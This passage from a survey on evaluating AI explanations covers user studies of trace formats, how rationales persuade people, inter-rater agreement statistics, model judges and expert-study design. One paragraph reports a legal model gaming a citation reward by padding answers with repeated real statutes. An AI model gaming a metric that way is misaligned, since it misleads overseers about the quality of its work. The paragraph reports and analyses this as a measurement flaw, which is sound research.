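Developers could also design a layout specifically for checking. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, August 2026) presents a format that splits a trace into self-contained steps. Each step states its goal, premises and result, and a reader can click on a statement to highlight the earlier ones it depends on. If a reader finds a mistake, they can comment on that step, and the model then keeps the steps before it and rewrites the rest.

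Schröppel tested the format on 80 people recruited online: 37 used it and 43 read ordinary step-by-step traces. Each person checked four solutions that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model already old by then, had written to school-level word problems. Two were right and two were wrong. The model made the errors itself, so they were not planted, but the researcher knew which answers were wrong.

| Measure | New format | Ordinary trace |
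|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers put right, among people who spotted at least one | 36% | 60% |

Users rated the new format significantly easier and more useful, but they scored lower on both measures of performance, though neither drop was statistically significant. Schröppel used a one-sided test for the ratings, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and a two-sided test for performance. With a two-sided test, the difference in usefulness would not have been significant.

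The last row covers only the people who recognised at least one wrong answer. That was 13 of the 37 people with the new format and 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces. This gap could also be due to chance, but a large share of both groups missed every error. Someone who accepted all four answers would have scored 50% on the judging task, not far below either group's average. Both groups still rated their trust in the system above 6 out of 7, although it had got half the problems wrong.

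Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of the format. With this model, traces in the format were about three times as long as ordinary ones, because each self-contained step has to repeat its context. The two groups also read separately generated solutions, so the errors in one format may have been harder to spot. The experiment therefore can't show that the format hurts readers, but it also doesn't support the idea that the format helps them catch errors.

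The format did help one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which solved 48.7% of the test problems with it and 36.7% without it. The format made almost no difference for the two larger models.

### Reasons that discourage disagreement

Explanations can also make people less likely to overrule bad advice. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In the experiment, 228 people screened real submissions to an MIT Solve competition for social innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to accept or reject, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared their decisions with those of an independent expert panel.

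Recommendations alone brought the screeners' decisions closer to the panel's. Adding a rationale made the screeners follow the advice more often without improving their decisions. They became especially likely to follow advice to reject, and so turned down more submissions that the panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly going against bad advice. The researchers attribute this to the rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

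Wright gives no effect sizes, so the article doesn't show how much a rationale changed decisions. Correctness is also less clear-cut than in the other experiments, because a submission that a panel wanted to advance may still have deserved rejection, whereas an arithmetic error is not a matter of judgment. The comparison between the two AI conditions is still informative, because the recommendations were identical and only the rationale differed.

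Separate experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues had a similar but weaker result. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. The first version of the Cohen team's paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". The August 2026 revision, which has a different title, reports that the differences among the four kinds of support tested fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and concludes that no single kind works for every task.

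People may not notice how much an AI system's arguments influence them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

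Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. After the task, 77% repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so these experts made no mistakes by following the agent. No group saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But the coin flip, like a planted fault, lets the researchers know what influenced each decision and compare that with the explanation. That comparison shows that most of the experts gave incomplete accounts of their own decisions, much as language models do when they follow a hint without mentioning it.

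### Why readers prefer explanations that don't help them

People can sometimes tell which explanations help them most, even when other explanations make them feel more confident. When Lim and colleagues asked 50 participants which layout made the steps easiest to understand, 21 chose plain reasoning, and 16 chose it as the best for detecting errors. It was the most common answer to both questions, and participants also located the most errors in it. But only 4 chose it as the layout that gave them the most confidence in a decision, compared with 16 for plan-and-solve and 15 for least-to-most.

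One likely reason is that readers don't notice when they misjudge a trace. If they miss an error, they think the trace was correct, and if they raise a false alarm, they think they have caught a mistake. A layout that prompts many false alarms can therefore seem excellent for critical reading. This could explain why participants most often named least-to-most as the best layout for critical evaluation, although it had the highest rate of false alarms. Similarly, Schröppel's participants who accepted wrong answers had no reason to doubt the format or the model unless they worked out the problems themselves.

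Readers' opinions of an explanation are most likely to match their performance with it when the AI's advice is right, because a convincing explanation then leads them to accept correct answers. When the advice is wrong, a convincing explanation leads them to accept errors, so they do worse with an explanation they like. A study in which most of the advice is correct can therefore make a persuasive explanation look useful even if it doesn't help readers catch errors.

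How much they differ probably depends on whether readers can check the explanation without relying on the system. A reader can redo a multiplication in a trace, and a physician can look up whether two drugs interact. The clinicians who saw the heat maps had no comparable way to find out why a patch of bone had led the model to predict pneumonia.

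## How far expert raters agree, and how agreement is measured

When physicians or lawyers rate ordinary explanations, researchers have no answer key, unlike in a planted-fault test, where they know which traces contain an error. They therefore usually report how far the raters agree with one another. Several statistics measure agreement, and they can give very different impressions of the same ratings.

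### One set of verdicts, several figures

Suppose two experts read the same 100 reasoning traces and call each one sound or unsound.

| | Expert B: sound | Expert B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: sound | 83 | 7 |
| Expert A: unsound | 7 | 3 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of traces on which the two experts give the same verdict, here 86%. But each expert calls 90 of the 100 traces sound, so they would often agree by chance. If they assigned verdicts at random at these rates, both would say "sound" for 81% of the traces (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsound" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a total agreement of 82%.

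*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Here it is 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22.

The *prevalence-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK, uses the same formula but sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible verdicts, however often the raters used each. That gives 0.36 / 0.50, or 0.72.

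If each expert had instead called 50 traces sound, and they had agreed on 43 sound and 43 unsound traces, percent agreement would still be 86%, but both kappas would be 0.72.

In the table, expert B confirms only 3 of the 10 traces that expert A calls unsound, compared with 43 of 50 with the even split. The ordinary kappa is therefore more useful for deciding whether to believe a verdict of "unsound". PABAK is the same in both cases because it is just percent agreement on a different scale.

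One argument for PABAK is that a low kappa may reflect the sample more than the experts. If nearly all the traces are sound, the experts have few chances to show that they can recognise an unsound one. In the table, only 17 traces got even one "unsound" verdict, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. If a paper prints the whole table, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

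### Which measure suits which rating

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree when they sort things into categories. A weighted version suits ordered categories, because it gives less weight to a disagreement between 1 and 2 than to one between 0 and 2.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)*

It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories or numerical scores. For the 100 traces it comes to 0.23, almost the same as kappa.

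For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated:

*intraclass correlation = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance due to raters)*

The intraclass correlation has several versions. Suppose one expert gives four traces 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Percent agreement is zero because the two scores never match. An intraclass correlation for *consistency* is 1 because it is not affected by the constant one-point gap, while one for *absolute agreement* is 0.77. Spearman's rank correlation is also 1, since both experts put the traces in the same order.

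| Measure | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories, as a first look | High whenever one category dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | Unstable when one category is rare |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Two raters, lopsided categories | Hides disagreement about the rare category |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, gaps in the data, most scales | Also unstable when one category is rare |
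| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Low when the items are all alike |
| Spearman's correlation | Rankings | Ignores differences in strictness |

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare. The physicians who graded lists of diagnoses reached a kappa of 0.66, and the students who picked the key step in a short trace reached alphas of 0.11 to 0.37, but the two groups also had different tasks and scales.

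### Experts who rejected different labels

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on tasks such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. To study the agents' reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a trace as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and so on, and link related steps. They concluded that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. That figure depends on the labels and links, so three experts reviewed them in 25 of 626 traces.

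The experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of items and with the model on 95.7%. Between experts, PABAK was 0.853 but Cohen's kappa was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues say kappa was low because nearly all the verdicts were "correct", so they prefer PABAK. But the low kappa also shows that the experts seldom objected to the same items.

A verdict of "correct" only makes sense for a label that already exists, so the experts were evidently checking the model's work rather than labelling the traces from scratch. The published percentages and sample sizes fit this reading exactly, and one can work back from them to how many of the model's labels and links each expert rejected:

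| Expert | Items reviewed | Items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 976 | 95 |
| Reviewer 2 | 975 | 5 |
| Reviewer 3 | 759 | 17 |

Reviewers 1 and 2 did not reject any of the same items. Reviewer 3 agreed more with Reviewer 1, who rejected 11 of the 17 items that Reviewer 3 rejected. The average kappa of 0.067 therefore combines one pair of experts with some real agreement and two pairs with none. Reviewer 2 may have had a more lenient standard or may have read less closely, but the figures can't show which.

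Experts checking a list of links can also easily miss omissions, because a missing link isn't there to reject. Claude was instructed to leave out links it was uncertain about, and the study counts evidence as ignored if the agent never used it, which in practice means no link leads from it to a later step. If Claude missed many links, the 68% is too high, and the experts could have agreed on every item without noticing.

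### Ranking ten models and judging one trace

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had ten language models plan experiments to find out which of 20 possible mechanisms explained a simulated chemical reaction. Two researchers from the authors' laboratory, both with chemistry expertise, independently scored 60 of the traces, six per model. They did not know which model had written a trace or how the study's automatic judges had scored it.

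They scored two aspects from 0 to 2. For predictive reasoning, a trace got 0 if it made no concrete prediction, 1 for something vague such as "should increase rate", and 2 if it spelled out how the results would differ from one mechanism to another. For experiment design, the score depended on how directly the proposed experiment tested the difference that the trace had identified. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the two researchers:

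| Aspect | Trace by trace | Averaged by model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | 0.651 | 0.940 |
| Experiment design | 0.727 | 0.596 |

For predictive reasoning, the two researchers ranked the ten models almost identically, although they often disagreed about individual traces. A researcher may be a little harsh on one trace and a little generous on the next, and averaging six traces cancels out much of this variation. A laboratory choosing between models could therefore rely on either researcher's ranking. But a patient or loan applicant has only one explanation, so the relevant figure for them is agreement on individual traces, which is a good deal lower.

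Averaging scores by model doesn't always raise the correlation. For experiment design, the correlation was lower between model averages than between scores for individual traces. With only ten models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.91, so the drop may be due to chance. Many of the designs also seem to have received full marks. If this left the models' averages close together, small differences in scoring could have changed the ranking.

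### Three lawyers, and two readers of mental-health reasoning

In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Chinese and American law. To check its reasoning, they gave three annotators with formal legal training 500 legal queries, each with two reasoning traces from different models. Without knowing which model had produced which trace, the annotators judged which was better, or whether they tied, separately for helpfulness and factual correctness.

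At least two of the three annotators chose the same option for 96.0% of queries, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.615. The 96% overstates how well they agreed, because many matches would occur by chance. If all three had picked among the three options at random, they would all have chosen differently only 22% of the time, so at least two would have matched 78% of the time. If they used the options about equally often, an alpha of 0.615 means that any two of them agreed on roughly 74% of queries, that all three agreed on roughly 63%, and that one trained lawyer disagreed with the other two on about a third.

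In *MIRAMIND*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how models reason about mental health. Their two evaluators were a psychological counsellor with more than 3,000 hours of practice and someone trained in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. The evaluators practised on examples together, then independently scored 100 traces from 0 to 2 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Percent agreement |
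|---|---|
| No unnecessary technical terms | 92% |
| No missing or redundant steps | 83% |
| Logical coherence | 85% |
| Informativeness | 86% |

The study gives no kappa for these scores, so a reader can't tell how good the agreement is. If the evaluators used all three scores equally often, 86% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.79. If they gave nearly everything the same score, kappa could be as low as the 0.22 in the two-expert example.

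Xiao and colleagues describe one disagreement in detail. A speaker who had played well at football called it a "terrible game", and a model correctly identified the distorted thinking. Its trace repeated the phrase "bad game". One evaluator gave the trace full marks for coherence because it was only reporting the speaker's view. The other took off a point because the trace seemed to present that view as fact. Both agreed on the conclusion and the evidence for it, so a one-point difference on such a scale can reflect a very small disagreement.

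### What more raters buy

Researchers can make ratings more reliable by averaging several experts. Each expert's score reflects the real quality of the explanation plus some error. The average of *k* experts keeps the differences in quality, but if the errors are independent, it divides their variance by *k*. This leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

*reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

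Here *r* is the reliability of a single rater. If it is 0.5, half the variation in scores is error. The average score of three raters then has a reliability of 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

| Reliability of one rater | Two raters | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Extra raters help most when each one is unreliable, but it takes many of them to make up for a vague scale. Ten raters who each have a reliability of 0.2 are together less reliable than a single rater with a reliability of 0.8.

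Readers also need to know whether a published intraclass correlation describes one rater or the average of the panel. The scale for admission notes had an intraclass correlation of 0.84 with three raters. If that value describes the average of the three, the value for a single physician would be about 0.64.

The formula treats every disagreement as error, which is a mistake when experts belong to different schools of practice. Suppose three surgeons who favour early operations give an explanation 5 points, and three who prefer to wait give it 1. The average is 3, the same as if all six had found it mediocre. Recruiting more surgeons would make this average more stable but no more meaningful. In a panel of three, the majority verdict would depend on which school had two members. Reporting each school's scores separately would show the split.

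Rules for combining votes can hide a split in the same way. Hu and colleagues recorded a tie whenever neither trace had two votes. If one lawyer preferred A, another preferred B and the third saw no difference, they recorded the same result as if all three had found the traces equally good. Xiao and colleagues allow for legitimate differences in one task, where a model chooses counselling strategies for a client. Several strategies may be acceptable, so they compare the model's choice with a set rather than a single right answer.

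### Can a model stand in for the experts?

Because expert time is expensive, many researchers have experts score a small sample, show that a language model agrees with them about as well as the experts agree with each other, and then use the model to score the rest.

A program can pass this test without reading the traces. In the example with the two experts, a program that calls every trace sound would agree with each expert on 90 traces out of 100, while the experts agree with each other on only 86. Its kappa with either expert would still be zero.

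Similarly, in their study of AI scientists, Ríos-García and colleagues report 95.7% agreement between the experts and the labelling model, compared with 92.6% between experts, and take this as confirmation that the model performs within the range of expert judgement. But the experts were reviewing the model's labels, so the comparison treats the model as a rater who accepted every label. An expert disagreed with the model only when she rejected a label, whereas two experts disagreed whenever only one of them rejected it. Unless experts often reject the same labels, this method will give the model the higher agreement figure.

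Seeing the model's label first may also have influenced the experts, much as the coding agent's preferences swayed the causal inference practitioners. Having experts label the traces before they see the model's answer would be a much better test.

The legal study provides stronger evidence. Its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the lawyers' combined verdict on 84% of queries, with a kappa of 0.756. That kappa is higher than the lawyers' alpha of 0.615, but a combined verdict is steadier than any one lawyer's and so easier to match. Assuming equal use, as before, an individual lawyer would match the combined verdict, which includes her own vote, about 86% of the time. So the model did roughly as well as one lawyer. It was also given the correct answer and a reference trace, which a person checking a new explanation would not have.

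Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's scores on 70 traces with the scores their evaluators had agreed on. Kappa was between 0.43 and 0.48 for three of the criteria. For logical coherence, the model matched all 70 scores, which is surprising because the two evaluators had independently agreed on only 85% of the coherence scores in the larger sample. The perfect match is therefore more a reason to re-examine the procedure than to trust the model's scoring.

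Samples this small contain very few bad explanations, which are the ones a judge most needs to catch. If a sample includes five and the model catches four, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. In the chemistry study, both automatic judges gave a zero for predictive reasoning to only three of the traces that the experts had also scored, and to none for experiment design. Kuroki and colleagues acknowledge that they have hardly tested the low end of the design scale. Their two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the models' experiment designs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but the judges' average correlated less closely with the experts' rankings, at 0.82 for one expert and 0.58 for the other.

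A bigger sample would not remove a bias that models and experts share. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, cite experiments in which meaningless equations made research look better to non-experts, and irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing. They tested whether the appearance of rigour also sways language models. In one scenario, an analyst reported a result from 2,400 customers with a margin of error more than 50 times too small. When six models reviewed this claim alone, each identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. But when one of four sources in a discussion made a similar claim with impossible statistics, the models named that source as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time. They chose a source that gave no method or statistics 7% to 36% of the time.

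The models were weighing sources, not grading explanations, so the experiment can't tell us how often a model judge makes this mistake. But it did find that a model able to detect an error can still fail to do so when it has several things to consider. If experts were impressed by the same kind of text, they would agree with the model more, but the ratings would get worse.

Better instructions can make model raters more consistent. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with human ratings that came without reasons. They had a model reason its way to a rating several times for each item, and kept one attempt that matched the human's rating. They then used this reasoning to train other models or to write clearer scoring guidelines. Both methods brought model ratings closer to human ratings, and the new guidelines also increased agreement between different models.

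The reconstructed reasoning is a post-hoc rationale. It may lead to a rating of 2 without containing the reason a person gave a 2, and Zhang and colleagues say that a match is likely but not guaranteed. Their method is useful for predicting ratings, but if the raters had a bad reason for their scores, a model trained this way could learn to reproduce the scores and attach a better-sounding reason.

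### Agreement about the wrong thing

All these statistics measure *reliability*, which is whether raters give consistent verdicts. *Validity* is whether the verdicts measure what they are supposed to. Consistent verdicts can still be invalid, but poor reliability limits validity. For example, ratings with a reliability of 0.5 can't correlate above 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with the quality they are meant to capture.

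An automatic check can be almost perfectly consistent without measuring what it is meant to measure. Hu and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its legal citations that referred to real statutes. During training that share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the right statutes hardly moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat the same real statutes, raising the average number of citations per response from about 3 to more than 12, which made the invented ones a smaller share of the total. The check still counted real citations correctly, but the result was no longer a good measure of legal reasoning.

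The chemistry study had a milder version of the problem. When Kuroki and colleagues told models to state what each mechanism predicted, the automatic judges' average scores for predictive reasoning rose for all nine models tested. The models' accuracy in finding the right mechanism did not clearly improve. Changes ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, and all could have been due to chance. The judges scored the text without information on how informative the proposed experiment would be, so a well-worded plan could earn full marks even if the experiment was of little use.

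Perfect agreement between experts can provide no evidence that an explanation is faithful. If ten mathematicians rated Claude's unfaithful explanation of 36 + 59, they would all call it correct, so percent agreement would be 100%. Kappa would be undefined, since chance agreement would also be 100%. Adding a hundred more mathematicians wouldn't help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters, and all of them lack the same information. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not establish whether a trace is faithful to the model's internal computation.

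## Designing an expert study of explanations

Most researchers who propose a way to explain AI decisions do not test it on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Going only by the papers' own claims, about 11% defined their objective formally, 11% included a user study, and 56% tested faithfulness. The researchers checked just 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 69% to 97%.

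Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a far lower share in a count from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. In 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, researchers had tested their explanations on people. (The laboratory's news item gives 126.) The true share is probably much higher, because the search missed user studies described in other words. The 11% from the three conferences alone is about 65 papers, half as many as Suh and colleagues found in the whole literature.

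Even the 128 studies were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some used only two or three experts, and some had participants choose between the new explanation and one with obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Fifteen of them (44.1%) had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and four had run a user study. Eight (23.5%) had not tested whether the explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

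### Why agreement with experts is a weak test

Jabbour and colleagues used a model that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A faithful explanation of its prediction for an 84-year-old patient would be "because she is over 80", which any physician would reject. A physician would accept an explanation that cited her fever and a shadow on the X-ray, even though it would be false. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge therefore marks down a true account of a model that doesn't reason like an expert. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this the "pitfall of plausibility" and explains that what experts know about the subject is independent of the model, so it can't show how the model works. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human-written "right answers" out of tests of faithfulness.

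The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) passes on a warning that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation itself. In experiments with image classifiers, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training which made explanations more plausible did not reliably make them more faithful.

When an expert disagrees with an explanation, either the explanation misdescribes the model or the model's reasoning is flawed, and the expert can't tell which. If a separate test has already shown that the explanation is faithful, the disagreement points to a fault in the model, which is how the asthma rule was found.

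Having experts rate faithfulness directly doesn't work either. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four clinicians compared pairs of explanations for 50 cases without knowing which method had produced which. The majority preferred the new method for the quality of its clinical reasoning in 39 cases, but they tied on faithfulness in 42. Agreement on faithfulness was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.06). A tie was reasonable because the clinicians could look up the patient's data but not how the model had used it.

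Studies in health care tend to measure whether explanations fit users' expectations. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analysed 82 user studies. Of these, 25 measured how far users had expected the information in the explanation, three measured whether the explanation was complete, and only one measured whether it was correct about the model. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a typical case, five clinicians rated explanation formats by how well they matched the clinicians' own way of understanding symptoms. Such ratings can help a developer choose a format, but they are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

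Some researchers want explanations to match expectations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), another review, lists this as a desirable property because it helps people accept and interpret an explanation. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI goes further in Stumpf, Teso and Daly's *Explainability in Focus* (2025), the report of a Dagstuhl seminar on evaluating explanations. He thinks an explanation should show why a conclusion is valid and need not reflect what the model did. That may be enough for a physician who only wants to know whether a diagnosis is sound, but it would not have been enough for CK, who wanted the real reason for her refusal.

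### What to settle before recruiting anyone

A study needs a claim that its results could refute, such as "Emergency physicians reject more of the model's wrong diagnoses when they see its explanations," rather than "our explanations are good." Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for papers: a precise objective, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness that suits the objective, a concrete use, and a trial with users in the intended setting. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), an account of the project, co-author Srinivas admits that the team's own papers don't always meet all five criteria, but suggests that researchers consider removing any claim that would be hard to falsify.

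Choosing what to measure is difficult because researchers have proposed so many properties of explanations. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported nearly 250 in 160 publications, many of them overlapping. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend starting from the system's purpose, listing the relevant properties, and finding a way to measure each. They advise measuring as many as possible without users, then ranking the rest by importance and keeping only as many as participants have time for.

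Researchers also have to decide who counts as an expert. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish formal training, practical experience and personal experience, such as a patient's, and they apply the distinction separately to medicine and to machine learning. A cardiologist, for example, may be a beginner at reading a SHAP plot. The studies in their review did not report what participants knew about machine learning for 102 of the 116 participant groups. Students and paid online participants are easier to find. The Dagstuhl group thought such participants could play job applicants in a study of hiring software, but doubted that they could stand in for hiring managers. People who helped develop an explanation method are also poor judges of it. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that these experts can be vastly overconfident in their understanding of the method.

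Experts are scarce, and many studies recruit very few. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the health-care review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged the small sample as a limitation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can recruit only a handful of experts to interview them thoroughly instead of calculating averages.

The sample of cases must include wrong answers, since a persuasive explanation does harm only when the answer is wrong. Researchers disagree about how many to include. One Dagstuhl design, for classifying tumours, has 20 images with three mistakes by the model, because more mistakes could quickly destroy users' trust and distort the results. In another, nurses decide which patient gets an intensive-care bed, and the AI is right 80% of the time. These rates are realistic, but with three mistakes, ten readers would produce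 only 30 judgements of wrong answers, and one unusually obvious mistake would account for ten of them. Including a higher share of wrong answers measures error detection better but may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

### What raters see and what they score

Raters should not know whether the model's answer is correct. A physician who knows that a diagnosis turned out to be right will probably read the reasoning more charitably, so the score will partly measure the answer. Blinding can't be complete, because a good physician often recognises the right diagnosis. The intensive-care design partly addresses this by having participants decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. Researchers then know which cases each person would have got right without the AI. Raters should also not know who or what wrote an explanation, so all the explanations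 need the same layout and roughly the same length.

A rubric for a diagnostic model could have four scores from 1 to 5:

| Score | What the rater judges | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the statements true of this patient and of medicine? | A false statement that could change the treatment |
| Completeness | Does the text deal with the important findings, including those against the diagnosis? | No mention of a finding that makes the diagnosis unlikely |
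| Clarity | Could a colleague follow it on one reading? | The colleague could not tell which findings support the diagnosis |
| Usefulness | Does it help in deciding what to do next? | It would make no difference to any decision |

The study must keep the scores separate, because an explanation with a dangerous falsehood and full marks for everything else would average 4 out of 5. Raters should also lower the correctness score for false statements, unlike on the R-IDEA scale, where raters give points for what a note includes.

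Here, "correctness" and "completeness" refer to an explanation's medical content, not to how accurately it describes the model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues use separate terms for information that is true in the field and reasons that are correct about the model. A published study should state which of these its raters scored. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) presents a general rubric for explanations and states that the rubric is not meant for judging whether they are true.

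Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that people often explain the same decision in different but equally valid ways. Raters therefore should not score an explanation by its similarity to one reference answer. Questions about usefulness work better when they describe a concrete use. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), physicians judged how plausible explanations were and whether they would use similar ones with a colleague; in most cases, they would not.

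Before the study, raters practise on cases that are not part of it and discuss their differences. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues did this when selecting papers for their review, with four people screening papers and discussing disagreements until their kappa exceeded 0.8. In the study itself, everyone should rate alone and submit their scores before any discussion. Otherwise a confident rater can sway the others and make agreement look higher than it is.

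### A measured outcome and a plan made in advance

A study should measure more than participants' opinions of the explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues think studies with people should measure whether explanations improve performance on a task, rather than whether users find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. The Dagstuhl designs combine questionnaires on trust and satisfaction with measures of performance. The intensive-care design, for instance, records how often nurses follow right advice, ignore right advice and follow wrong advice. For an audit, the Dagstuhl group considers task performance irrelevant and would instead test whether the auditor understands the system.

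Self-reports are a poor substitute for such tests. Of the 33 studies in the health-care review that measured understanding, 17 did so only by asking users whether they understood. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues find this surprising, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

Researchers should register the analysis before they collect data, including the main outcome, the rules for excluding participants and the result that would count as failure. Registration is especially important when a study tests faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses how existing tests differ in what they compare, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores. Because of these differences, two tests can rank the same explanations differently, and a researcher who chooses a test after collecting the data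 can probably find one that the explanations pass.

### A worked design for a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital is considering a language model that reads the records of emergency patients with breathlessness and gives a diagnosis with a short explanation. The hospital wants to know whether the explanations are faithful and whether they help physicians catch wrong diagnoses. The numbers below are illustrative.

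The researchers collect past cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis. They randomly choose 80 that the model got right and 40 that it got wrong.

Forty emergency physicians take part in the decision experiment. Each reads 24 cases, and the model's diagnosis is right in 16 of them and wrong in 8. For each case, the physicians write down their own diagnosis, see the model's, and then make a final decision. They see an explanation with half of the right diagnoses and half of the wrong ones. Every case goes to eight physicians, four of whom see the explanation, and nobody sees a case twice.

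This gives 160 decisions about wrong diagnoses with an explanation and 160 without. If physicians reject half of the wrong diagnoses when they have no explanation, the experiment can reliably detect a change of about 16 percentage points. This figure is rough because decisions by the same physician are not independent. A hospital that wants to detect a smaller change needs more physicians.

One diagnosis in three is wrong in this experiment, presumably far more than in practice, so the researchers have to reweight the results. Suppose explanations raise physicians' acceptance of right diagnoses by 3 percentage points and of wrong ones by 6. In the experiment, the gain and loss cancel out. If the model is wrong in only 10% of real cases, accuracy would rise by about 2 points, assuming that physicians behave the same way when errors are rarer.

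Six other physicians rate explanations with the rubric. Each of the 120 cases appears in only one version:

| Version | Cases | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own explanation | 60 (30 right, 30 wrong diagnoses) | What the hospital wants to know about |
| Shuffled: the explanation for another patient with the same diagnosis from the model | 20 (10 right, 10 wrong) | Whether raters check the text against the record |
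| Opposite: an explanation that the model wrote on request for a rival, wrong diagnosis | 20 | Whether a persuasive case for a wrong answer scores as well |
| The model's own explanation with one planted error | 20 (all right) | What share of errors raters find |

Three physicians rate each case, so each of them reads 60.

The shuffled and opposite versions are *control explanations*, which should get low scores if the ratings are meaningful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. It cites earlier research on methods that gave the same explanations even after researchers randomised the model's learned parameters, so those explanations were not about the model. Likewise, if raters score shuffled explanations as highly as real ones, their scores do not depend on the patient.

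Researchers can use the planted errors to estimate how many errors the model's own explanations contain. If a rater catches 70% of the planted errors and reports seven real ones, there were probably about ten real errors in total. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If they are harder to spot, ten is too low.

### Testing faithfulness without raters

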